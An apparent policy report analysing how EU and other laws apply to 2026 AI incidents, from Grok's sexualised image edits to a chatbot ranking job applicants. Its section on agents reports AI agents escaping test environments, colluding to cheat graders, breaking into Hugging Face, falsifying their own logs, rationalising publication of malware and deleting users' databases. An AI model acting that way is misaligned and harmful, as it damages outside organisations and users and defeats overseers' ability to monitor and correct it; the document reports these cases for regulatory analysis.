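Professional duties don't guarantee careful use either. 商傳媒's *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a report in EUobserver, describes interviews that a research team led by Júlia Keserű held with more than 50 hospital staff, academics and patient advocates in Europe. The team found that doctors were putting identifiable patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini, without their hospitals' approval, to cope with paperwork. Hospital managers said that EU rules on data and AI were often contradictory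 and very hard to follow in full, and European start-ups building health tools struggled to get into public hospitals. General chatbots, which nobody had approved for medicine, were the easiest tools to reach. Keserű blamed the number and complexity of the rules, but warned that simplifying them at the expense of patients' rights would create new risks.

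## Image tools used to make sexual images of real people

Unlike doctors who paste patient records into ChatGPT, many people who used xAI's chatbot Grok around New Year 2026 meant harm. On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk's social network X gave its users a Grok feature for altering photographs. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), a user could take an online picture of a real person and type an instruction such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Grok then posted the results on X. Requests peaked at almost 200,000 on 2 January, according to an analysis cited in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

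### Counting the images

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to find pictures of women and the other to find sexual ones, and staff checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

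The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. With help from AI, the CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. That total includes images of men and children, so it roughly agrees with the estimate of almost two million images of women.

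The CCDH's figure for children is less certain because it scales up just 101 sexualised images of children in the sample to more than 23,000. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes about age could add to the uncertainty. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2 percent of another 20,000 images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that share includes pictures that weren't sexual.

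The three million figure covers "sexualised" images, a category that includes bikinis and underwear as well as nudity. Viewers also can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed, so the figure is not a count of crimes or victims.

### What the rules required beforehand

The EU's task-based rules placed very few requirements on Grok's new photo-editing feature. Editing photographs isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act banned eight practices, such as social scoring, but making sexual images was not one of them.

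The closest rule was Article 50, on transparency. It requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers have to disclose deep fakes. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes an exception to the marking duty for tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies. A tool that undresses people in photos is unlikely to qualify. But none of these duties applied in January. They began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

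Labels would have changed little. People on X could already tell that Grok had made the pictures it posted, and such a picture can humiliate the woman in it even if everyone knows it's fake. Machine-readable marks could help platforms find and remove copies, but only after the harm has started.

The EU's compute threshold concerns other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Many apps that undress people in photographs probably run on image models far below the threshold. California's SB 53 took effect during the episode, but it defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so the three million humiliating pictures don't qualify.

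Conduct rules did cover the users. A 2011 directive requires EU countries to punish people who make or share child sexual abuse material. A 2024 directive requires them, by June 2027, to criminalise publishing without consent fakes that show someone in sexually explicit activity. X also put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes its warning that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it.

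### The company and the platform regulators

Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" by 3 January, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). X limited the image feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January (The Independent, *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*). The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images, and 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

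If X could add these restrictions within about two weeks, it could probably have added them before launch. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks from their services. They must also carry out a fresh assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, so X arguably should have done one before 29 December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed all three variants of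 Grok, because each is either part of X or a related system. The argument is clearly right for the variant that posts on X.

The European Commission's investigation of X is still open, and such cases are slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but did not reach its preliminary view on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A final decision against a platform can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

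The UK communications regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It can fine X up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The case remains open.

Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI image that a user shares on a platform like any other post, so X has to deal with an illegal one as it would an illegal photograph. But the law firm Katten explains that the act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. The act therefore covers Grok's public posts much better than pictures someone makes privately in a chatbot app.

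Ofcom also lacks a quick remedy. It can ask a court to disrupt or block a service, but Ofcom's head of online safety concedes in a letter to a parliamentary committee that this isn't especially fast (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Griffiths suggests a new power to order urgent interim action.

### The ban in the AI Act

EU legislators added two prohibitions to the AI Act in July 2026, in the same law that postponed the high-risk duties. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December and don't exempt systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cooley. Most companies that violate them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models that break the rules specific to them is less than half of that.

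One prohibition covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The conditions for providers are the same under both. The prohibitions apply an ordinary task rule to apps whose purpose is to make such material, so a provider breaks the law by putting one on the market.

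A general image tool, such as Grok, falls under the ban only if the forbidden output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes to the system, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse. A tool that could make such images but reliably doesn't is not banned. Legislators explicitly left providers free to develop the technical ability.

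The amending law's preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also plan for foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a filter that users routinely defeat by rewording a request probably wouldn't be enough.

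Here is how the ban on images of adults would apply to some tools:

| Tool | Position of its provider |
|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photographs | Banned, unless it reliably collects proof that the person shown has consented |
| General image editor that undresses people on request and has no effective filter | Banned |
| General image editor with up-to-date safeguards that one user manages to defeat | Allowed, if the provider takes reasonable steps to correct the weakness |
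| Open-weight model that refuses such requests until somebody retrains it | Probably allowed, because retraining looks like a significant technical change |
| Editor that shows people in swimwear | Outside the ban, if no intimate parts are visible |

This rule is stricter than the one for hiring tools. Cedar, the chatbot company that avoided the high-risk label by excluding recruitment in all its documents, couldn't avoid this ban the same way. The ban would depend more on how its chatbot behaves under foreseeable misuse than on the restrictions in its manual.

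The swimwear exclusion matters because "put her in a bikini" was a typical request to Grok. The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the three million images may therefore fall outside the ban. Legislators had reason to exclude such images, since a shop's virtual fitting room also puts customers in bikinis, but a woman whose colleague does this to her photograph has to rely on other laws.

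The ban also applies to deployers, but only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. It doesn't cover accidental output or lawful use of a badly protected tool. Private users aren't deployers, so the ban doesn't seem to cover the typical X user who made such pictures for amusement. Criminal law does cover those users, and the amendments leave it in place.

National authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). But Orrick notes that the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms, and for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X fits both descriptions, so the small office that oversees the most capable models must also supervise it.

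The office has not yet decided which safeguards it will expect. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the Commission adopts them, providers have to judge for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate.

### Was the existing law enough?

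X's warning to users implies that the user is responsible for these images. On this view, a person who asks for an illegal picture has chosen the victim and wants the result, and the police can prosecute. The argument resembles a16z's comparison of AI to a hammer. It is right that the user is to blame, and the new ban does not excuse them.

The number of cases is the difficulty here, as in Ball's example of 10,000 frauds in a day. The CCDH's estimate is equivalent to more than 270,000 sexualised images a day. If the police spent one hour on each of the estimated 23,000 images of children that Grok produced in eleven days, and ignored everything else, the work would occupy 13 officers for a year. Some users made many pictures, which would reduce the work, but others live abroad or use anonymous accounts. X could restrict every user at once by changing the system, as it did on 14 January.

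Vergnolle makes a better argument against new legislation, which is that the EU might do more good by vigorously enforcing the rules it already had. This is persuasive for X, because the Digital Services Act already required it to look for such risks, and a new prohibition won't help much if the Commission also takes years to enforce it.

*Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), argues that EU rules act only after the harm, depend on victims to find and report the images, and put their strongest duties on the largest platforms. Most of the harm, they write, is on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found sexual deepfakes linked to 50 of them, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

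The headline figure includes more than manipulated images that were still live. Only eight members, all women, appeared in such images. For 22, the researchers found a page that named the member and linked to tools for making manipulated images, and many of the other results were leftover search entries. But the pages with links are good evidence for a rule about tools, because they give visitors the means to make new images.

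The new ban can apply to the providers of those tools, since it has no threshold for compute, revenue or number of users. Collecting a fine from an anonymous company abroad is harder. Shultz and colleagues therefore want duties on the businesses such companies depend on, including app stores, payment providers and web hosts. They also want the rules to cover pages that link to the tools, and the misuse of open-weight models.

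The ban also does nothing about pictures already online, as *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the hotline network INHOPE, points out. The United States and the UK now require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. The EU has no fixed deadline, so a woman in Paris who reports a fake of herself can't know how long it will stay up.

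## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, in which a model plans and carries out many steps by itself, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody at either company had told the agents to attack a real target, whereas X users had asked Grok to undress strangers in pictures.

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. Developers run such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they switch off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability. The attacks are meant to stay inside an isolated environment where they can't hurt anyone.

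### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started in May, when the company was training several research models that it never meant to release. Some agents running on these models found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had enabled. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The people leading the response didn't know what the agents had been using the service for, and the company restarted its hacking tests.

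The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks used a message board they had made to look for a way to cheat together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test marked its answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway to help the group. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's marking software didn't make the check they were trying to fool.

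The agents took over some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and limited private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the break-in on 16 July. Activity inside OpenAI's network set off an alarm in its monitoring on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

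Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they say so. They didn't study the earlier episodes in training or OpenAI's own inquiry. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI. That account is unflattering enough to be believable, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out.

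### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, each involving a different Claude model and a different outside organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left them connected. The models therefore reached real computers without breaking out of the test environments, and mistook those computers for part of the exercise.

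The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software on a public site would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated and published it. Within about an hour, 15 real systems ran the software. An internal research model broke into one company, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

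Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how far they do what their developers want. This is mostly fair, though less so for Opus 4.7. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

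### Why a list of uses misses a test

The EU's list of high-risk uses includes neither model testing nor hacking, and OpenAI wasn't offering its research model to anyone for any purpose.

Legislators could add hacking tests to the list and require a secure environment for them, which would have covered both companies. But OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training in May, so the list would have to include training too. A developer could also avoid the duties by testing less, which would leave everyone worse off.

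Even a longer list of tasks would assume that a person chooses the task. OpenAI gave its agents exercises, and the agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from the original challenge.

Conduct rules are also hard to apply here. Hacking is a crime in most countries, but the offence usually requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended it. A civil claim for carelessness would fit the facts better, since an internal team had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier. But Hugging Face would have to bring the claim, and it has been working with OpenAI on the investigation. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that this raises the question of whether "I didn't want this to happen"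 is enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

### The research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. MLex (2026) notes an exception for testing in real-world conditions. That exception doesn't fit an escape well, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and neither company had planned a trial on other people's servers.

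Much therefore depends on whether a model is "on the market", which normally means that somebody has supplied it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved, was already on sale. The research model that led the attack wasn't on sale, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as a prototype "never intended for public release". The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training compute probably wouldn't have exempted it.

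The European Commission has two arguments for covering such a model. It told Soares that the duties on the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. It told MLex that internal use, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

The lifecycle argument works well for a model on its way to customers. The Commission already expects a provider to notify it before training finishes, which would make no sense if every duty began at release. The argument works less well for a prototype never meant for customers, where the Commission needs the internal-use argument instead. Its guidelines partly support this, since they treat an in-house model as on the market if its use affects people's rights, and OpenAI's agents took private data. But that passage seems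 to be about companies that deliberately use a model on people, and the break-in was an accident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators will have to update the Act if the exemption covers these incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating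 in the real world.

Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better. The exemption lets developers experiment without regulatory duties while the experiment stays in the laboratory, which is no longer true once an agent is inside another company's servers. But a company facing a fine would point to the words "placed on the market", and a court might well hesitate to punish it based on what legislators probably meant. Lagodinsky's request for a clear interpretation now is reasonable for both sides.

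### Which incidents must a company report?

Under the EU AI Act, a company whose model carries systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Signatories to the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, also accept deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report isn't an admission of fault.

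OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one of the next. The difference could depend on which models are involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and agents running on it copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so OpenAI could hardly treat the whole incident as research on an unreleased model. If the unreleased prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it.

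In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the only model involved was an internal research model. If Anthropic never sells that model, whether the company must report the break-in depends entirely on how the Commission views internal use.

An incident can also fall outside the duty to report if it causes no harm. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it, and later filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so it isn't obvious which deadline, if any, applied. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but wouldn't say when.

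The Commission seems to read the duty more broadly. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the report was required, the research exemption can't cover every test that goes wrong.

A provider also has to notice an incident before it can report it. Outside researchers found the wiki, Hugging Face found its own intruders before OpenAI did, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case, after a scandal elsewhere prompted it to look. A stricter definition of "serious incident" wouldn't help providers notice incidents sooner, but a duty to review test records regularly might, since Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to look.

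The American state laws have a similar weakness. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident as California's SB 53, so a break-in without injuries or huge damage can count only under the part about a model that deceives its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted in July that the Hugging Face break-in met that part of the definition, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that at least a fifth of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, to fool the automatic marking rather than the staff, and that about 7 percent of the records they evaluated contained successful but minor falsifications.

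This makes deception easier to argue than it was in July. But the law also requires that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet. They object to the whole design because a company has to answer such questions before it knows whether to report, when reports are supposed to help answer them. They would instead require a report when an event is likely to change the government's understanding of the risk. They also want reports to be more detailed, with more time to write most of them.

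Their test suits surprises better than a list of injuries does. It also gives companies a lot of discretion, because a company can always decide that it wasn't surprised. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators narrow that discretion by writing detailed rules. For now, companies largely decide what to report, when and how (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

### The Commission's response

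The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in August. It asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they do when a model breaches containment (Mondaq, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The Office judged these documents insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests, Constantin reported in October.

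In November the Commission asked for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Stanciuc said formal cases could follow in December or January, though the Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would focus less on the break-in than on the weeks before it, when OpenAI missed the warnings. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

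The AI Office's sanctions were designed for products. On paper, the Office can fine a provider or ask it to withdraw a model, though Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that fines are the most it can impose. A withdrawal request would have had no effect on OpenAI's prototype, which was never on sale and which OpenAI had already deactivated by 28 July. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can always say it has shut one model down and now uses another. Pandit would rather have regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, and possibly restrict models' internet access until the companies have fixed the safety problems.

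This is an argument for attaching some duties to the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. OpenAI's faults were in its monitoring, internal communication and test-environment security, which all outlast any single model. California's SB 53 comes closest to covering such faults through its summaries of internal-use risks, but the summaries are confidential and depend on what the developer has noticed. An open letter that Uuk describes raises the same concern about the EU, where the most demanding duties depend on companies' own statements. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check those statements independently.

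### Agents given ordinary work

Agents can also do damage when their users ask for something routine. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole operational databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise press reports, so its entry is evidence that the losses happened but does not reliably explain how.

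The research exemption doesn't apply here, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market. Losing a business's entire database might also count as serious harm to property, though the Act doesn't settle whether data is property. So OpenAI may have had a clearer duty to report some of these deletions than it would have had for a break-in by its prototype alone.

The task rule offers much less. Writing code and tidying files aren't on the high-risk list, so the high-risk duties don't apply to an agent whose stated purpose is coding, however much it can delete. If its provider advertised it for any task, paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines might make it high-risk, and the provider would have to design it for logging and human oversight. Both would help to prevent accidental deletions, but they would be required only because the agent could also be used for something like judging job applicants.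 A competitor that excluded the listed uses from its marketing could sell an equally destructive agent without them.

Agents also make it harder to say that a system's purpose is fixed before anyone uses it. Suppose a small lender asks a coding agent to clean up its loan records. Some customers have no credit score on file, so the agent works out scores from their payment histories and fills them in. The provider sold the agent for coding and the lender asked for tidy records, but the agent chose to score people's creditworthiness, which is a use the law lists.

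A lender that turns a general tool into a credit-scoring system can take on a provider's duties under the Act, but this lender didn't decide to do that and may not know that the scores exist. The Commission's plan to assess linked agents together doesn't help either, because no one here had the listed purpose. A practical answer would be to require a record of what an agent does, whatever its purpose, so that the lender could at least find the scores.

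Suppose the manager's firm gives a coding agent access to its customer database, and the agent deletes it. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, but it excludes the loss of data used for work and applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the provider or on ordinary negligence law, and the provider would ask why the firm had no backup and had let the agent delete things. Those are fair questions for a software company, but the manager of a small firm may not have known to consider them, and the provider could have made its agent ask her before deleting anything.

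## One hiring decision under all three kinds of rule

Suppose the manager's firm advertises a job and 200 people apply. She uploads their CVs and the job description to the general-purpose chatbot the firm pays for, asks it to rank the applicants, and interviews the top 20. She rejects the other 180 without opening their CVs, and they don't know that a chatbot ranked them.

In this example, one company both trained the model and sells the chatbot, so it has a separate role under the AI Act for each activity.

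### The model and the chatbot

The company makes a general-purpose model, so it has had to document the model since August 2025 and, if the model is above 10^25 FLOP, assess its risks too. Little of this helps the 200 applicants. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights, so a model that scored women lower everywhere might meet it. But the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out for every signatory are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer could probably meet its duties without testing how its model ranks CVs.

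The chatbot is treated differently because the high-risk list, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". This is true even though the manager makes the final choice.

If the company sells the chatbot for any task at work without excluding hiring, the chatbot is high-risk under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines. The company then has to assess and document it as a hiring tool, and the firm is a deployer.

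### What the firm owes as a deployer

*Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, lists the deployer's duties. The firm must follow the provider's instructions and make sure its input data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell all 200 applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it uses the system on its own workers, it must first tell them and their representatives.

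The firm also has to assign oversight to somebody with the necessary competence, training and authority. The manager has the authority, but she looked only at the top 20, so nobody could have noticed if the chatbot made a serious mistake at number 140. Reading a random sample of the rejected CVs would be an easy improvement, though the Act leaves the exact measures largely to the provider's instructions.

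If the firm finds that the ranking was unlawfully biased, it may have a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It would then have to tell the provider immediately, followed by the authorities. This reporting duty could be the most useful one, since a provider that hears from several employers can fix the tool for everyone. But it only works if the firm looks for bias, and Article 26 doesn't expressly require a statistical check.

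A rejected applicant can also ask for an explanation under Article 86 if she believes the decision harmed her fundamental rights. According to *Deployer obligations*, published by the Austrian regulator RTR, the firm must explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This is more than Colorado's new act guarantees. The firm may struggle to comply, because if the manager asks the chatbot why it ranked someone 140th, it will give a plausible reason that may not be what determined the ranking.

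### Who has to assess fundamental rights

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harms are likely, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then send the results to the authorities.

The manager's firm doesn't have to do this assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A town council using the same chatbot to rank the same 200 people would need an assessment, while a supermarket chain ranking 50,000 applicants a year would not. This makes sense as a rule about public power but is hard to defend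 for hiring, because the harm to an applicant doesn't depend on who owns the employer.

Industry groups had proposed removing the duty in the 2026 amendments. Legislators kept it but let deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, welcomes this compromise. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027.

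### When the firm becomes the provider

Now suppose the chatbot isn't high-risk, because its provider has excluded hiring in all its materials. Article 25 decides whether the firm takes over the provider's role. Under the amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone becomes the provider of a high-risk system who

- puts their own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
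- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a clear example of a company changing a chatbot's purpose. The company's software sends a general chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully designed prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company is the provider of a high-risk system, although it changed nothing inside the chatbot. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

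The manager did much the same thing by hand. If the firm counts as a provider, it has to manage the system's risks, document the system, assess whether it complies and register it. The Act lets providers of hiring tools assess compliance without an outside body, but a firm with 20 employees would still need the chatbot company's help to do it properly.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but normally has to help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. Providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk use are exempt. The chatbot company is one of them, so the firm would take on a provider's duties without being entitled to this help.

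There may be a way around this. Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and help it needs. Schnurr points out that this duty has no exemption for suppliers who forbade high-risk use, and that nobody knows which rule prevails. A small firm is unlikely to win that argument with a large AI company. The chatbot company may not know that the firm has become a provider, since the Act doesn't seem to require the firm to tell it.

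If the firm buys a dedicated hiring tool instead, the tool is high-risk from the start, and the firm's role depends on whether it changes the tool. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then feeds the tool attendance records and performance reviews to choose staff for promotion, and adds a feature that judges video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

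Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for every vacancy, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings menu. How such changes are classified depends heavily on what the vendor foresaw in its original assessment. The more narrowly a vendor describes its tool, the more responsibility it passes to its customers. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to address this.

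### What data protection law already requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates what the firm does with people's data, whatever tool it uses. The firm needs a lawful reason to process the 200 CVs and a suitable contract with the chatbot company, and it must tell applicants how it uses their data. It probably also has to assess the risks in advance, because it is systematically evaluating people in a way that significantly affects them.

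Article 22 of the GDPR matters most here. It generally forbids decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as rejecting a job application does. It may apply even if the manager says she made the decision herself. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives it relies on it heavily.

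By that reasoning, the chatbot's ranking probably was the decision for the 180 people whose CVs she never opened, but a human decided on the 20 she interviewed.

Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist. The manager has only 200, which she could read in ten hours at three minutes each. Explicit consent is another exception, but people who want a job are hardly free to refuse. So she probably broke the law, and reading the CVs herself would have avoided the problem. The Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22 in a separate package of amendments, which was still under negotiation in mid-2026, according to ECNL.

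### What equality law already requires

EU equality directives have for two decades or more forbidden discrimination in recruitment on grounds such as sex, ethnicity, age and disability. This includes indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. Intent doesn't matter, and the firm can't avoid liability by blaming the chatbot.

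The hard part is proving that the chatbot is biased. Suppose 100 of the applicants are women and 100 are men, all about equally qualified, and the chatbot's top 20 contains 6 women and 14 men. The selection rates are 6 and 14 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43, far below the American warning level of 0.8. But a fair ranking would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so even someone with all the data from this vacancy couldn't be sure that the chatbot was biased.

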